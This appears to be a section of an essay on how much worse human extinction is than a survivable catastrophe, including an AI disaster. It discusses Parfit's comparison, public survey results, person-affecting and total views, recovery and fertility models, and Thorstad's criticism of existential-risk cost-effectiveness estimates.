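Permanent disempowerment remains the largest gap in the estimates. Rosenberg's team wanted to include dystopia in their definition, but could not find a test by which a judge could decide whether it had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* now has separate questions on mass deaths, smaller AI disasters and large economies sliding into authoritarianism. Forecasters could answer a similar question about control, such as whether elected governments in 2050 will still be able to shut down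 the AI systems that run their armies. People who disagree about whether a loss of control would be permanent, and how bad it would be, could then forecast the same event, though the answer would not settle either disagreement.

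## How much worse extinction is than a disaster people survive

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

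His reason was that survivors could have a very long future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would leave 80 million who might continue that history, which would end if they died too.

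The low estimate of 10^16 future people is about 1.3 million times the number killed in the war that leaves survivors. Matthew Rendall, who writes on population ethics, quotes a similar estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse". All of this assumes that the survivors can rebuild. If they recover with probability r, and the future is worthless if they don't, the war that kills 99% destroys a share 1 − r of the future's expected value, and killing the last 1% destroys the remaining r. So if only the long-run future counts, Parfit is right whenever recovery is more likely than not.

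### How people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. They lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable, and did not say what caused the deaths. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. These people then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The table gives the share who chose the second, in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

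| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The bare comparison | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A wonderful future follows unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to draw attention away from human deaths. Both raised the share in Britain, though in the United States the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes afterwards. Among Oxford students, the share was 37% for the bare comparison and 77% when the question described a wonderful future. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, it was 86% for the bare comparison.

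The reminder more than doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, but it included most of his argument, that humanity could have a long future after losing 80% of its members and would have none after losing everyone. Half of the British participants and six in ten Americans still disagreed with him. The last version stipulated that humanity would recover and then live in a world without war, crime or sadness. Most people accepted Parfit's conclusion when they could assume such a long and good future, though nobody can be sure of one in practice.

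Newer evidence suggests that people don't set their priorities by a calculation of this kind. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of participants in both the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. But Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be the highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

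Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold. They asked one group of Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the group's median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not significantly change how they would divide resources between extinction and everyday problems. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change priorities either.

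### Whether future people count

Parfit's comparison gives weight to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On the *total view*, adding a happy person improves the world just as making an existing person happier does. Extinction is then bad partly because it prevents every happy life that would have followed. *Person-affecting* views start from the idea that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If failing to be born harms nobody, extinction is terrible because 8 billion people die, and killing the last 1% is not much worse than killing any other 1%.

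The EA Forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes person-affecting views that also cover people who are not yet alive, as long as they will exist whatever we do now. On these views, it is wrong to plant a bomb with a thousand-year timer, even though none of its victims has been born. If humanity died out in a hundred years, the deaths of everyone alive then would count, but the lives their descendants would have had would not.

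Both approaches have consequences that are hard to accept. Parfit argued that the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. A policy that uses up the Earth's resources also changes who meets whom, and so who is born. The people born into the poorer world would not have existed under a different policy, so they can't say it would have been better for them, but using up the resources still seems wrong.

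Judging outcomes by how the worst-off people fare doesn't help. Parfit imagined every nation except France ceasing to exist. The French end up much worse off than before, but better off than the poorest nation would have been, so the world has improved by this standard. Parfit admitted he had not found a theory that avoided all these difficulties.

People who do count future lives also have to weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose the future holds 130 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. Its value is 100 if a unit of each counts equally, but −20 if suffering counts five times as much. Greaves notes that views giving very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction would be bad. People with such views can still have strong reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it would involve terrible suffering and the machines that replaced us might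 create more.

Some reasons to want humanity to continue also don't involve adding up happiness. Parfit mentions people who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and who expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many present activities, such as cancer research, would lose much of their point if we knew that nobody would live after us, even if we all lived out our own lives. Stefan Riedener draws on Thomas Aquinas's theology to argue that driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure to fulfil our God-given nature. Ordinary people's reasons are similar. Those that Coleman's participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

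Reasons like these support Parfit's claim that the deaths of the last 1% of people matter far more than their share of the total. They give less support to the factor of a million, because the end of a tradition is a single loss, regardless of how many people might have carried it on.

### A worked example

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and face two risks from AI. There is a 10% risk of a disaster that kills half of them, after which civilisation has a 97% chance of recovering fully and otherwise has a worthless future. There is also a 1% risk of extinction. (The 97% comes from the bottom of the range that Rodriguez has since abandoned, so it is only an illustration.)

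| | Survivable disaster | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 10% × 4 billion = 400 million | 1% × 8 billion = 80 million |
| Expected loss, if the whole future is worth 100 | 10% × 3% × 100 = 0.3 | 1% × 100 = 1 |

Measured by present deaths, the risk of the survivable disaster is five times as bad as the risk of extinction. Measured by the whole future, the risk of extinction is more than three times as bad. Any of these changes would put the survivable disaster back on top, even for someone who cares only about the long run:

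- The chance of recovery is below 90%.
- The chance of extinction is below 0.3%.
- Humanity recovers, but the future is permanently about 7% less valuable than it would have been.

Most people care about both the living and the unborn. If N is the expected number of future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, the expected loss is 400 million + 0.003N for the survivable disaster and 80 million + 0.01N for extinction. The risk of extinction is therefore worse if N is more than about 46 billion. For someone who gives possible future people a tenth of the weight of living ones, the threshold is about 460 billion. Which risk is worse therefore depends on the expected size of the future as well as on the choice between ethical theories.

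A permanent loss of 7% could easily happen if the population never grew back. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, divide the percentage of future lives a disaster prevents by the percentage of present people it kills. Extinction scores 100/100, or 1, and the disaster in the example scores 3/50, or 0.06. But if the population stayed at half its former size forever, the disaster would score slightly more than 1, and the expected loss of future lives would be about 5 instead of 0.3.

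Whether the population grows back after a disaster depends on why people have children. In Thomas Malthus's model, land and food limit the population. If a disaster kills half the population, the survivors have twice as much land each, so they have more children until the population returns to its old level. If couples instead aim for the family size their society considers normal, the population has no tendency to return to its old level. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, parents also weigh the wages they give up to raise children. In that model, a disaster can leave the population permanently smaller, sometimes by a larger percentage than it killed.

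Recovery also depends on what is lost besides people. In a summary of the work, Alexandrie contrasts a pandemic, which leaves farms and machines to the survivors, with an asteroid that destroys people and equipment in equal proportion. After the asteroid, each survivor has no more equipment than before. If natural resources also shrink in the same proportion, even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery.

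Alexandrie and Eden are right that technology could recover even if the population did not. Their ratio is a less reliable guide to spending, because it measures value for money only if governments already divide their resources sensibly among threats to people now alive. They also urge considerable caution about their estimates, which assume that the causes of fertility stay stable far into the future. A thriving civilisation half the size of ours has lost half its value only on something like the total view, and someone who cares mainly about science, art and justice might think it had lost very little.

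### How a survivable disaster changes later risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord called anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe an *existential risk factor*, even if it could hardly cause one by itself. His main example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if everyone knew the great powers would not fight each other. On those figures, great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point of the risk, though very few such wars would kill everyone. Ord had written that such a war seemed "almost unthinkable" this decade, but in a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he concluded that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

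An AI disaster could be a risk factor in the same way. Governments might blame each other for it and rush to build military AI, or take emergency powers and never give them up. Suppose humanity recovers from the disaster in the example, but the chance of a later existential catastrophe rises from 15% to 21%. The chance of avoiding one then falls from 85% to 79%, a loss of about 7% of the future's value. That is roughly enough to make the survivable disaster the greater long-run danger.

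A disaster might also frighten people into protecting themselves better. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami led to a regional warning system. Ord observes that Covid exposed weak global institutions but also sped up the development of vaccines. The First World War led to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent a second world war twenty-one years later.

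If the disaster in the example cut the later risk from 15% to 12%, the long-run gain would outweigh the 3% chance of never recovering. The deaths of 4 billion people would then count as improving humanity's prospects, which is a good reason to distrust any calculation that leaves out the people alive at the time. Nor could anybody predict a change of three percentage points with any confidence. Governments also learned from the missile crisis after very few deaths, and while they were still able to negotiate. Smaller accidents may well make the world safer on balance, if people investigate them honestly. A disaster that killed billions would probably do more harm than good to later safety, because it would weaken the institutions that have to learn from it.

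### Thorstad's criticism

The case for putting extinction first depends on N being large, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts the total view for the sake of argument and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, but he still thinks the usual calculations greatly exaggerate the value of preventing one.

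He first disputes a calculation by Bostrom. If 10^16 people could live in the future, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. That cut is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about these risks put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. People today can reduce the risk in their own century but have little influence over the ten million centuries that follow.

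Thorstad's second point is that preventing one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

This gives 4 centuries when r is 20% and 99 when r is 1%. Removing all the risk for one century raises the total to 1/r, a gain of one century whatever r is. So arguing that every century is extremely dangerous weakens the case that safety in this one has astronomical value.

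With 10 billion lives a century and a 20% risk, N is 40 billion. The two risks in the worked example are equally bad when N is 46 billion, so here the survivable disaster is worse, even on the total view. In Parfit's comparison, the step from killing 99% of people to killing everyone would be about five times as great as the step from killing nobody to killing 99%, rather than a million times as great.

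The effect on cost-effectiveness can be just as large. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risks would, in one of their models, save a year of life for $18 to $50. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century and the programme reduces risk only in its own century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities.

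His third point is that birth rates are falling. The average number of children per woman has dropped from more than 5 in 1965 to about 2.3, and is below 2 in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born if current trends continue. This would also put N below 46 billion.

It is fairer to call these three things disputed assumptions than mistakes. The main reply is that danger may not stay constant. As in Arepo's models, the present could be a time of perils that ends in lasting safety, perhaps because advanced AI helps to control other threats. A 1 in 1,000 chance that people get through this period and then live safely on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives a century, would alone add 100 billion to N. To keep N below 46 billion, one has to be almost certain that no such future will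 happen, and a few decades of falling birth rates can't justify that much confidence.

Thorstad accepts that a time of perils would save the argument, but he doubts that there is one. He also points out that people have sometimes overlooked how heavily the argument depends on one. His criticism succeeds to that extent, because anyone who gives extinction overwhelming priority must explain how humanity would become safe. The reply also gives great weight to a small probability of an enormous benefit, and many people reasonably refuse to let such probabilities settle every decision. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, another EA Forum post, argues that the measurable benefits of health programmes fade within decades and that those of preventing extinction probably do too. Extinction is permanent, but the benefit of preventing it could be lost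 if something else killed everyone fifty years later.

### What difference it makes to priorities

The choice between counting present deaths and counting the whole future matters most for measures that help at only one stage of a catastrophe. Consider a sealed refuge for 1,000 people that gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving an event that would otherwise kill everyone. If the risk of that event is 1%, the refuge saves one life in expectation among people now alive. It also saves 0.1 of a future worth 100, a third of what the survivable disaster puts at stake in the long run. Emergency food that prevents a tenth of the deaths in the survivable disaster saves 40 million lives in expectation, but may do little for the long-run future if the survivors were going to recover anyway. (Against an AI that searches for survivors, neither might help.)

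Climate change illustrates the same conflict. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000. He expected large parts of the Earth to remain habitable even with 10 or 20 degrees of warming, but stressed that the human cost would be terrible. Someone who ranks dangers only by existential risk will therefore put climate change far below AI, but may not if they also count the people it could kill or impoverish. A similar choice arises within AI, between protecting hospitals and power grids from attack and preventing any system or small group from taking permanent control.

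Many precautions are worth taking on either view, because an event that could kill everyone usually has to begin as something smaller. Testing models for help with biological weapons, reporting near misses, keeping manual controls for water and electricity, and being able to shut down an AI system can all stop damage early. The interests of people alive today are enough to justify much of this. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives in expectation. Thorstad puts the cost of saving a life from malaria with bed nets at $5,000. At that rate, the cut in risk would be worth up to $40 billion. Alexandrie and Eden also think that many measures against global catastrophes would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

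The case for spending much more than that on extinction alone depends on the long-run future, and the public has so far been reluctant to put preventing extinction first. In Coleman's surveys, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority when asked about it by itself, but a separate sample ranked it below law and order. Governments may therefore find it easier to win support for precautions that also prevent smaller disasters.
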